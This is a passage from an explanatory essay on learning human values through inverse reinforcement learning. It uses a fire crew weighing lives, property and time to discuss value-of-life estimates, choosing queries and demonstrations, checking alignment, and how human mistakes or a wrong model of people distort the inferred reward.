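The other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. If one more death per 100,000 workers a year goes with an extra six cents an hour, a full-time worker earns an extra $120 over a year of about 2,000 hours. Multiplying by 100,000 gives $12 million again. Most studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, so β₁ is a proportional increase, which they multiply by the average wage.

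Viscusi collected 1,025 estimates from 68 studies, with a mean of $12.0 million in 2015 dollars and a standard deviation of $16.0 million. A larger review, the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, covers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, including surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. Its averages are about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries.

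Income is perhaps the most important reason for these differences. Someone who gives up less money for safety may do so because they have less money, so a value learner cannot use two people's exchange rates to determine which of them cares more about staying alive.

Governments use estimates of the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from adjusting for changes in prices and real incomes under a method the department adopted in 2013.

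### Objections to the price of risk

Published estimates may be too high because researchers and journals prefer striking results. Without that preference, imprecise estimates would fall evenly on both sides of the precise ones, so a shortage of low estimates suggests that some were never published. Viscusi reports that Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles corrected for this in 2012 and cut the average by 70% to 80%. They used only the estimate that each study's authors considered best, and Viscusi argues that this selection adds its own bias. The bias toward high estimates appears with or without this selection, but the size of the correction depends heavily on which estimates are included. Using all 1,025 estimates, the corrected mean is $8.1 million, or $11.4 million for studies with better data on deaths at work. Using only the best estimates, the means are $3.5 million and $4.4 million.

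Dangerous jobs also often differ from safe ones in ways the data don't record, such as heat, noise or prestige. Some researchers have therefore looked for changes in risk that are unrelated to these differences. Greenberg and colleagues cite two such studies, with results in 2019 dollars. One used randomly assigned safety inspections and found values between $8.5 million and $10.6 million. The other used changes in airbag rules and found median values between $10.6 million and $13.0 million. These results are close to the ordinary wage estimates, which is fairly reassuring.

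Greenberg and colleagues address the problem by studying 430,000 US soldiers who decided between 2002 and 2010 whether to reenlist. The army changed its bonuses often, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed the risk of dying. For infantrymen, expected deaths over four years rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007. The strictest comparisons were only between soldiers who had joined in the same year, in the same occupation and for the same length of service.

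In a noisy choice model of reenlistment, an extra $1,000 of bonus raised the probability of reenlisting by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by about 0.26 points. A soldier therefore needed about 0.26/0.46 × $1,000, or $565, to offset a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, which gives $565,000 per statistical life. Across the study's models, the average was generally between $500,000 and $900,000, roughly a tenth of typical civilian estimates.

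Small risks have small effects on behaviour, so estimates like this need many people. With about 45% of the soldiers reenlisting, a simple comparison would need about 290,000 soldiers in each of two groups to detect a drop of 0.26 percentage points at two standard errors. That assumes the groups' risks differ by 1 per 1,000. If they differed by 7 per 1,000, roughly the increase across the whole army between 2002 and 2007, and the effect grew in proportion, about 6,000 soldiers in each group would be enough.

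Workers may also misjudge the risk, and then their wages reflect the danger they believe they face, not the true danger. Greenberg and colleagues reply that soldiers were unusually well informed, since the army published its deaths and 61% of the soldiers had deployed to a combat zone. They also found similar results under several assumptions about how soldiers estimate risk. This defence is reasonable for soldiers but less convincing for a roofer choosing between two firms.

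In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning dollar values to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reported that it will resume only when it is "confident enough in the modeling". Its administrator wrote that it would still consider lives saved. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported ranges and margins of error for decades, and that it still estimates the costs to industry, which are uncertain too. An agency that doesn't state a dollar value still has to decide how strict to be, and each decision implies a limit on the value it places on a life, as the states' speed limits did.

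For a value learner, the most important objection is that the price may change with the size of the risk. Most studies assume a single value. Greenberg and colleagues let it vary, and for men in combat jobs they found the following:

| Expected deaths per 1,000 soldiers over four years | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
| 1 | $180,000 |
| 8 | $370,000 |
| 24 | $2.02 million |

If a learner observed these men accepting only the smallest risks and assumed a constant exchange rate, it would underestimate what they wanted for the largest risks by a factor of 11. Even the largest risk here is only 2.4%, far below the risk faced by a person trapped in a burning warehouse.

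## Choosing which observations to collect

The wars determined the soldiers' risks, and the five conflicts in the fire log arose by chance. A learner that can choose its observations doesn't have to wait for lives and property to conflict. It can ask the fire chief what the crew should do if a search would cut someone's risk of death by one percentage point but cost $100,000 of stock.

### Sorting values by asking

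Ranking values by asking about pairs is the same task as sorting a list. One standard method, binary insertion, adds values to the ranking one at a time. The learner compares each new value with the value in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Placing a value among seven others takes three questions, and among 15 it takes four. For k values, the total is at most about k log₂ k. The exact maximum is 25 questions for ten values and 69 for 20, close to the minimums of 22 and 62 given earlier for any method.

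A chief who follows the crew's ranking in only nine answers out of ten will sometimes mislead the learner. To guard against this, the learner can repeat each comparison until one answer leads by three, which takes 3.74 questions on average. Ranking the fire crew's values takes two comparisons, lives with property and property with time, so the learner needs about 7.5 questions. When it only watched, it needed about 750 call-outs to settle lives against property. If those conflicts were ten times rarer, it would have to watch 7,500 call-outs, but it would still need only about 7.5 questions. The repeated questions have to differ in their details, because a chief who remembers the last answer will probably give it again.

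The learner also has to keep the stakes fixed across comparisons. With the lives-first weights of 6.6, 4.4 and 2.2, one point of risk outweighs $100,000 of property, and $100,000 outweighs one hour. But if the learner then compares one point of risk with four hours, time wins by 8.8 to 6.6. The three answers form a circle, even though the chief has been consistent, because the learner changed the amount of time from one hour to four.

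The learner can also ask about choices that the log may not contain. One answer at the crew's break-even price of $150,000 per point of risk gives over four times as much information about the shift between the two rewards as one of the log's conflicts at $100,000.

### Experiments that remove ambiguity

A learner can also change the environment and watch what the person does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity of rewards into two kinds. Representational ambiguity comes from changes to the reward that never affect behaviour in any environment, such as doubling every score, so experiments can't remove it and don't need to. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in others.

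They first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The reward depends only on the state, and the person always acts optimally. The experiment has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each pair, the person can stay put or move to the other state, and so reveals which of the two is better. The winners meet in new pairs until one state remains, which is the best. A second tournament finds the worst.
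2. In every other state, the person can stay for certain or take a gamble between the worst state and the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible break-even points each time. The break-even odds give that state's reward on a scale from the worst to the best.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, it takes seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place the remaining states between them. The total of 21 somewhat understates the work, because the experimenter has to see what the person would do in all 100 states of each environment.

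The second stage assumes that people will accept a small enough chance of the worst state to avoid any lesser loss. If the best state is a fire with no losses and the worst is a death, a crew with a strict ordering will accept the loss of the stock rather than take any gamble between those two states. After seven halvings, the learner will conclude that losing the stock is within 1% of losing nothing in value. The tournaments would still put the states in the right order.

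Real experimenters can't make actions lead anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a limited set of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of possible rewards, whatever the person does there. They proved that this greedy method rules out nearly as much as the best possible plan while using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

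They tested the greedy method on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid, where the learner could put up walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's value by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy method, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had already reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. These results again depend on the learner seeing the agent's whole policy in each maze.

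### Choosing the next environment from a list

Villin and colleagues work with individual demonstrations instead of whole policies. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and can request a demonstration in any of them. It knows how each environment works, which features the reward depends on, and how consistent the expert is. It then proceeds as follows:

1. During a warm-up, it requests demonstrations from each environment in turn, until its estimate of the weights is good enough to guide its choices.
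2. It calculates an information matrix for each environment. This is the Hessian from the section on demonstrations, and it measures how much a demonstration there reveals about each possible change in the weights. The sum of these matrices over all the demonstrations so far is the accumulated information.
3. It calculates each environment's information gain, which is the largest ratio, over all possible changes in the weights, of what one more demonstration would reveal to what the learner has accumulated.
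4. It requests a demonstration from the environment with the largest gain, updates the weights and returns to step 2.

To apply the rule to the fire log, we can treat the three kinds of call-out as three environments and the log itself as the warm-up. Only conflicts between lives and property can reveal one particular change in the weights. The log has five such conflicts, so a sixth would add a fifth to what the learner knows about that change. By the same reasoning, another conflict between property and time would add 1/25, and another routine call-out 1/970. The learner would therefore request conflicts between lives and property until it had 25 of them.

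After that it would alternate between the two kinds of conflict, and if it ever had 970 of each, it would start requesting routine call-outs too. Routine call-outs don't help with the ranking. The rule includes them because it is designed to find a reward that works well in every environment on the list, so a learner that only needs the ranking should leave them off.

Villin and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a policy trained on the learned weights would lose in the worst environment on the list. The loss is at most that environment's information gain times a factor that grows only logarithmically. After the warm-up, the largest gain falls roughly as 1/n for n demonstrations, so the loss does too. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. A learner that instead cycled through 100 fire stations, only one of which ever faced conflicts, would waste 99 of every 100 demonstrations.

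In an environment that isn't on the list, changes in the weights that can't be detected in any listed environment may cause a further loss. More demonstrations from the listed environments do not reduce this loss.

The warm-up is the weak point, because routine call-outs reveal so little that the condition in the proof would require billions of demonstrations for the three kinds of call-out above. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues instead set the warm-up to a third of the total, and they also tried leaving it out.

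The first experiments used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. How the learner chose among the ten made no difference when they were equivalent, but choosing helped a good deal when they differed in irregular ways. The table shows the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from one of these irregular sets.

| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss |
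|---|---|
| Largest information gain from the start | 0.126 |
| Warm-up for a third of the demonstrations, then largest gain | 0.136 |
| Each in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.244 |

The second test used 100 small mazes with the same three goals. Without a warm-up, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took 100 by going through the mazes in turn. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the guarantee requires a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

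The method often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. In these mazes, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other. Someone designing the experiment by hand would probably have thrown these mazes out.

All the experts in these tests were simulated, and their consistency was known exactly. For fire crews, this method may in practice mean choosing which stations' logs to read. If lives and property conflict in 5% of one station's call-outs, reading about 75 of them should be enough to settle the ranking, instead of 750, provided its crew has the same priorities as the others.

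### Demonstrations chosen by a teacher

A teacher who already knows the priorities can choose better examples than a learner still trying to infer them. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gives the example of teaching a robot to prefer roads through green areas. From one starting point, the demonstrator takes a longer green road instead of a short one, which shows the preference clearly. The route from a second starting point shows only that shorter roads are better, and the route from a third shows nothing about what the demonstrator prefers.

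Each demonstrated action implies that its expected reward was at least as high as any alternative's, which rules out some weights. The algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the largest volume of the remaining weights. In four navigation tasks, learners given optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The best starting points were usually places where two routes were almost equally good.

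The same idea applies to the fire crew. Suppose the crew values a life at $15 million and never lapses, and the learner knows only that the figure is below $100 million. The table shows how many conflicts it takes to narrow the value to a $2 million range.

| Who chooses the conflicts | Conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| The chief, who knows the answer | 2 |
| The learner, which halves the range with each question | 6 |
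| Nobody, with break-even values spread evenly up to $100 million | About 240 for 95% confidence |

The chief shows the crew giving up $140,000 of stock to cut a risk of death by one point, but refusing to give up $160,000 for the same reduction. At one conflict per 200 call-outs, the last row corresponds to about 48,000 call-outs.

Brown and Niekum found a flaw in measuring uncertainty by volume. If the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the learner infers that they are exactly tied. The weights that satisfy an exact tie form a flat slice with no volume, so the algorithm stops even if there is more to teach. For example, suppose a crew sometimes searches and sometimes doesn't when one point of risk costs $150,000. The learner can infer the crew's exchange rate between lives and property, but may still know nothing about how the crew values time.

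Their covering method from the last section avoids this by picking demonstrations according to how many of the inequalities implied by the expert's policy they cover, not by volume. They also built a learner that accounts for a teacher having chosen its examples, and it learned more efficiently from those examples than a standard method did. This matters for ranking priorities too, because if half of a chief's training cases are conflicts, the learner shouldn't infer that half of all call-outs are conflicts too.

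### Teaching across several environments

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited feedback in one environment, even from a perfect teacher, can fail to rule out a wrong reward. This happens whenever a second environment has trade-offs that no combination of the first one's trade-offs can reproduce.

To construct the wrong reward, the proof finds a change in the weights that affects none of the comparisons in the first environment but affects one in the second. It then adds enough of that change to the true weights to reverse the second environment's preference. The fire log leaves this kind of gap when it contains no conflicts between lives and property, as an earlier section showed.

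Their teaching algorithm therefore solves two covering problems. It first looks for the fewest environments that together make every inequality available, and then for the fewest pieces of feedback within those environments. They tried it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava to avoid, keeping a fifth of each for testing. On the test layouts, using the learned reward led to no loss in the grid worlds and almost none in the layouts with lava. The same amount of feedback spread at random across the environments did worse.

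The random method used slightly more environments than the covering method, averaging 5.2 compared with 4.3 for demonstrations in the grid worlds. So the covering method's advantage came from which environments and examples the teacher picked, not from greater variety.

The best kind of feedback depended on how much was available. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, because each one compares an action with every alternative at every step. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between trajectories narrowed them more than demonstrations did, in line with the results of Skalse and colleagues. The simulated teacher knew the true reward and never made a mistake, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

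### Whether people teach this way

Cooperative IRL explains why someone might make an extra effort to be understood. Brown and colleagues describe it as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, which only the human knows. The human therefore gains from helping the robot learn, even if doing so lowers the reward now. Suppose a robot with the property-first reward is about to take over 1,000 call-outs. Under the crew's lives-first reward, it would lose 2.2 in each of the five conflicts between lives and property, or 11 in total. A demonstration that corrected the robot would be worthwhile if it gave up less than 11 in reward, even if it was a poor way to fight that particular fire.

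People seem to change their behaviour when they teach. Brown and Niekum cite a 2016 study by Ho and colleagues, in which people gave different demonstrations when teaching a task than when doing it.

People don't necessarily teach well. Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach one of four navigation tasks. The participants only had to choose where each demonstration started, because the software filled in the best route from there. Of the 40 who received no advice, only five chose an optimal set of demonstrations, and none of those five were working on the two tasks where the weights were less balanced.

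The other 40 received a short explanation that a path is more informative when the alternatives are also good options. Seventeen of them taught optimally. Average uncertainty about the reward fell in all four tasks, although the difference was statistically significant in only one, with ten people in each group. Even with the advice, most people's teaching was far from optimal. Some assumed the longest path would be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal.

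A learner that assumes it has an expert teacher could infer too much from an example. For instance, a fire chief may pick a dramatic rescue for a training course just because they think it makes a good story.

### Checking a ranking instead of learning it

Sometimes a robot already has a reward function, and the task is to check whether it is the right one. Brown and colleagues call a robot aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's.

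Their test pairs each action that is best under the person's reward with each worse action in the same state, and the robot passes only if its reward ranks the best action strictly higher in every pair. They then remove any comparison that follows from the others, which is how the island test in the last section was reduced to two questions. The ranking must be strict because a robot with zero reward for everything would pass a test that allowed ties, and could then do anything.

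Checking a ranking takes fewer questions than learning one. The examiner needs nine questions to check a strict ranking of ten values, one for each pair of adjacent values, whereas a learner that sorts the values from scratch may need 25.

The gap can be much larger for rewards. Brown and colleagues proved that an examiner who can build any environment, and see the robot's whole policy in it, needs only two environments, however many states there are. The likely reason, in terms of Amin and Singh's gambles, is that the examiner already knows the right break-even odds for each state and doesn't need to search for them. The examiner can offer slightly better odds than break-even in every state of one environment, and slightly worse odds in every state of the other. A robot that takes all the gambles in the first and none in the second must have nearly the right reward.

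An examiner who can only ask what the robot would do in particular states can never be certain. If the robot's policy has some randomness, it might give the right answer during the test and do something else next time.

A test also needs someone to supply the right answers. In the driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built their tests from a simulated person's preferences, and collecting more than 50 preferences improved accuracy very little. Their test based on real people's preferences was much less accurate, so the harder part of testing may be knowing what the person prefers. In the fire crew example, an examiner who doesn't already know whether lives come first can't use a test to find out.

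### What questions and drills can miss

Most of the experiments above used simulated experts, whose answers and actions are generated from the same reward. A real fire chief's answers and actions may not reflect the same reward, because a chief answering questions at a desk has time to think, knows the odds and may want to give the answer that sounds best.

Asking more questions will make up for the chief's answers being noisier than the crew's conduct, but it will make things worse if the answers are biased. Suppose the crew puts property first in nine conflicts out of ten, while the chief says "lives" in nine answers out of ten. The learner will probably reach odds of 729 to 1 for the wrong ranking after about four questions.

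The five real conflicts in the log are a useful check. If the crew put property first this reliably, the chance of it protecting the person in at least four of the five would be only about 1 in 2,000. The check is much weaker for small discrepancies, because a crew that put lives first in only 75% of conflicts would still have a 63% chance of doing so.

Drills have a similar problem, because the crew knows that the person in the smoke is a dummy. An experimenter can't make the conflicts real either. To apply Amin and Singh's method literally, a fire service would have to take engines away from a station and see whom the crew saved. The service could more reasonably study the searches of probably empty buildings described in the last section, since crews have to make those decisions anyway.

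A learner's queries also have to cover the right values. If its list is lives, property and time, no query will test how the crew weighs its own safety, and the learner may misinterpret some answers. A chief who says not to search a collapsing warehouse might be protecting the firefighters, but the learner will treat the answer as evidence that property ranks above lives. Ordinary logs reveal little about the ranking, but they can show that a value is missing from the list, as when crews repeatedly leave buildings early while property is still burning and no other call is waiting.

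## When people err or the learner's model of them is wrong

Suppose a fire crew saves the stock in a burning warehouse because it wrongly believes that nobody is inside. The log records only that the crew put property before a life. A learner that assumes the crew knew someone was inside will count this choice as evidence that the crew values property over life.

The table shows how errors like this affect a learner that has observed enough conflicts to determine exactly how often the crew protects the person. The crew has the lives-first reward from earlier sections, and every conflict is between one percentage point of risk and $100,000 of property. The learner sets α to 1 and assumes the crew knows what is at stake.

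| How the crew really chooses | Protects the person | Inferred advantage of protecting the person |
|---|---|---|
| As the learner assumes | 90% | 2.2 |
| In haste, with half the usual consistency | 75% | 1.1 |
| Wrongly thinks nobody is at risk in 20% of conflicts | 72% | 1.0 |
| Wrongly thinks nobody is at risk in 60% of conflicts | 37% | −0.5 |
| Always thinks the risk is half what it is | 25% | −1.1 |

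Haste makes the crew's preference look weaker, but it can't reverse the ranking, because choosing more randomly only moves the rate towards 50%. Mistaken beliefs that always favour property can push the rate below 50% and reverse the ranking. This happens if, in more than about 45% of conflicts, the crew wrongly thinks that nobody is at risk.

When people misjudge most conflicts, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. With the crew that misjudges 60% of conflicts, a learner that stops when one side leads by three, as in earlier sections, settles on the wrong ranking 84% of the time. If it waits for a lead of six, which it takes to mean odds of more than 500,000 to 1 that its ranking is right, it is wrong 96% of the time.

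As the log grows, the estimate settles on the reward that best reproduces the crew's behaviour under the learner's model, even if it is not the true one. Villin and colleagues analysed an expert whose behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, and wrote that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." If the learner is wrong only about how consistent the expert is, the error just rescales the weights.

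### Telling preferences from mistakes

A learner could also try to infer the crew's mistakes from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the learner already knows the person's policy in every situation, so more observations would add nothing.

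For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to pick a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The fire log therefore has many explanations, including these:

| What the crew wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Lives first, then property, then time | Picks the option it prefers in nine conflicts out of ten |
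| Property first, then lives, then time | The same, except that when lives and property conflict it picks the option it likes less nine times out of ten |
| Nothing | Follows habits that happen to match the log |
| The exact opposite of lives first | Usually picks the option it likes less |

These explanations predict the same choices in every call-out, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is always 1. The choice between them still makes a large difference to a machine that will act on the crew's priorities, although the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy such a machine adopts, some reward that it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

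Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so any explanation that fits must be roughly as complex as the policy itself. Three trivial explanations come close to this minimum:

- The planner always produces the observed policy, and the reward is zero for everything.
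- The planner picks the highest immediate reward, and the reward is one for the observed action and zero for any other.
- The planner picks the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is minus one for the observed action and zero for any other.

Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so it also adds very little to the length of a program. A preference for simplicity therefore can't separate the crew's priorities from their opposite. Counting the program's running time doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three trivial explanations, but not a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

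These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would accept is much more complex than the trivial ones, but this is a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their choices would have to include the size of the effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed-reward problem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

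### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, assuming that trained crews usually do what they are trying to do would rule out the possibility that a crew nearly always picks the option it likes less.

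This reply works well for extreme cases but less well for the ones a learner is likely to get wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would agree that a crew misled by a false report did not put the stock first. They would probably disagree about a crew that never asked whether anyone was inside, which could be a mistake or a sign that it didn't much care.

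Evidence of how someone reached a decision can help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. The two motives imply exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, as long as the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. A radio recording of the fire crew's commander saying that the building was empty would serve the same purpose.

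### Learning biases from examples

Knowing the rewards in some cases, or assuming that people are fairly good at what they do, might also be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested both ideas in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 12 simulated demonstrators in small mazes where seven squares added or subtracted reward. Some demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 also chose with some randomness.

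The learner modeled the planner with a neural network and had 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| What the learner assumes or knows | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is always optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator follows the noisy choice model | 79.7% |
| The true reward for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |
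| No rewards, but the planner starts out close to optimal | 86.4% |
| No rewards, and the planner starts out with no such assumption | 2.6% |

The learner with no assumptions was also the best at predicting behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in new mazes, compared with 62% for the learner that knew most of the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect something close to this, since a planner and a reward can together fit behaviour very well even if the reward is useless by itself.

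The labels helped, but whoever supplied them had to know what the demonstrator wanted in seven cases out of eight. Starting the learner with a model of a near-optimal demonstrator worked almost as well and needed no labels. Both versions assume that a person makes the same kinds of mistake in all similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. A crew's errors in routine call-outs may be a poor guide to its errors when it has to choose between saving lives and saving property.

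The neural network was also a less accurate planner than an exact method. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum and the network with known rewards earned 86.9%. When the exact planner wrongly assumed that biased demonstrators were optimal, it earned at least 87% if they weren't noisy, but only 8.7% for a noisy demonstrator with no other bias.

This doesn't mean biases are harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, and that the learner then only has to go there and stay. A learner could therefore score almost 100% while ranking the other six squares in the wrong order, so the test is weak evidence of whether it could rank a person's values.

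### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from a choice model before the reward inferred from unlimited data becomes unreliable. They judge reliability by whether the inferred reward leads to the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, by whether it puts all policies in the same order.

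A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tolerate any departure from it, whether the goal is to find the best policies or to put all policies in the right order. A learner that uses the noisy choice model still finds the best policies whenever the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in every state. This is why the fire crew's ranking stayed correct as long as the crew protected the person more than half the time. But to put all policies in the right order, this learner can be wrong only about α.

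These theorems allow any reward function. If the learner instead assumes the reward is a weighted sum, mistakes in one kind of call-out can distort what it infers about another. Suppose the lives-first crew lapses in 2% of routine call-outs because someone mishears the radio, while the noisy choice model predicts one lapse in 60,000. Even with an unlimited log, the best fit then has weights of 3.0 on lives, 0.8 on property and −1.4 on time.

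The order is still right, but the implied value of a life has risen from $15 million to $36 million, and the weights now imply that the crew enjoys working late. If one point of risk conflicted with $200,000 of property, a machine with these weights would protect the person, but the crew would usually save the property. The wrong model lets routine call-outs change the exchange rate between risk and property, even though they carry almost no information about priorities under the right model.

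The learner's errors about the environment or the discount factor can do more damage. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in either can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from zero to one where 0.5 means that two rewards are nearly unrelated.

In the barn example, suppose the crew's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. Many shaped rewards fit the crew's choices equally well, and the learner may pick any of them. If a machine then plans with the crew's actual discount factor, the shaping no longer cancels, and the value of containing the fire is off by 0.01 times the potential of the contained state. This error is only 0.2 with the earlier potential of −20, but with a potential of −1,000 it is 10, which is large enough to make the machine let the barn burn down.

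This is a worst case, because a learner has little reason to pick such an extreme reward, and a short list of features can rule out shaping. But a crew that misjudges who is inside is also planning for a different environment from the one the learner assumes, and this can reverse the ranking even without an extreme reward. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about which options a person had can be catastrophic. If a crew had no breathing equipment and this isn't recorded in the log, the learner will treat every search the crew couldn't make as a choice of property over lives.

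### When people put things off

Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Under this rule, preferences can change as time passes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example, with k = 1, of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining scores −1, exercising at the next step scores −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later scores 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which scores 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

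A resolute person joins a gym and exercises as planned. A naive person joins with the same plan but goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home too, so they don't join. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting and optimal behaviour would infer from the naive person's choices that they don't mind paying for a membership they don't use.

A fire crew could put off hydrant inspections in the same way. Suppose an inspection takes an hour now and cuts someone's risk of death by 0.6 points at the next step. With the lives-first weights, the hour is worth 2.2 and the lower risk is worth 3.96, but the delay halves this to 1.98, so the crew usually skips the inspection. A learner that assumes almost no discounting and optimal choices will infer a weight on lives of less than 3.7 per point. If it already has the correct weight for property, 4.4, it will rank property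 above lives.

Knowing how the crew discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment with a time limit, some other reward produces exactly the same choices but has different best policies under ordinary discounting. The exception is when the first step of delay reduces rewards by the same fraction under the crew's discounting and ordinary discounting. This ambiguity matters if a machine is supposed to pursue what the crew cares about without copying the crew's habit of putting things off. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the case in which the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

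### Estimating beliefs along with priorities

Rawat and Rust note that both economists and machine-learning researchers assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Those beliefs don't have to be true, so a learner could in principle estimate them together with the reward.

To tell mistaken beliefs from different priorities, a value learner needs situations in which it knows what the crew believed. A crew that puts lives first but wrongly thinks nobody is at risk in 60% of conflicts protects the person 37% of the time. A crew with accurate beliefs and a mild preference for property does so equally often, so no number of these conflicts will distinguish the two.

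When the person is visible at a window, the lives-first crew will protect them 90% of the time, and the other crew still only 37%. The learner then needs roughly eight such conflicts to reach odds of 99 to 1. If one conflict in five is like this, that takes about 8,000 call-outs, compared with 750 when the learner could assume the crew's beliefs were accurate and the rival ranking was a mirror image. The learner also has to assume that the crew cares as much about people it can't see, which may not be true.

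*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead takes the reward as known and estimates the limits of a simulated driver's attention. For comparison, it fits a standard IRL model that assumes full attention but can include a reward for driving over patches of ice. When a driver crosses ice they failed to notice, such a model can explain the mistake only as a preference for driving over ice.

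A learner can get useful evidence from people's mistakes if it models those mistakes better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models with human feedback, cites earlier work in which learners inferred rewards better by modelling people's systematic irrationality than by assuming perfect rationality. Its own method lets a person's reliability depend on both the response they are judging and the overall situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. That could matter for a fire log that begins with new recruits, whose early choices may reflect inexperience more than priorities.

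### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

The learner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) needs only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, not a model of how people make mistakes. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. If these limits are correct, adding demonstrators can only narrow the set and never excludes the true reward.

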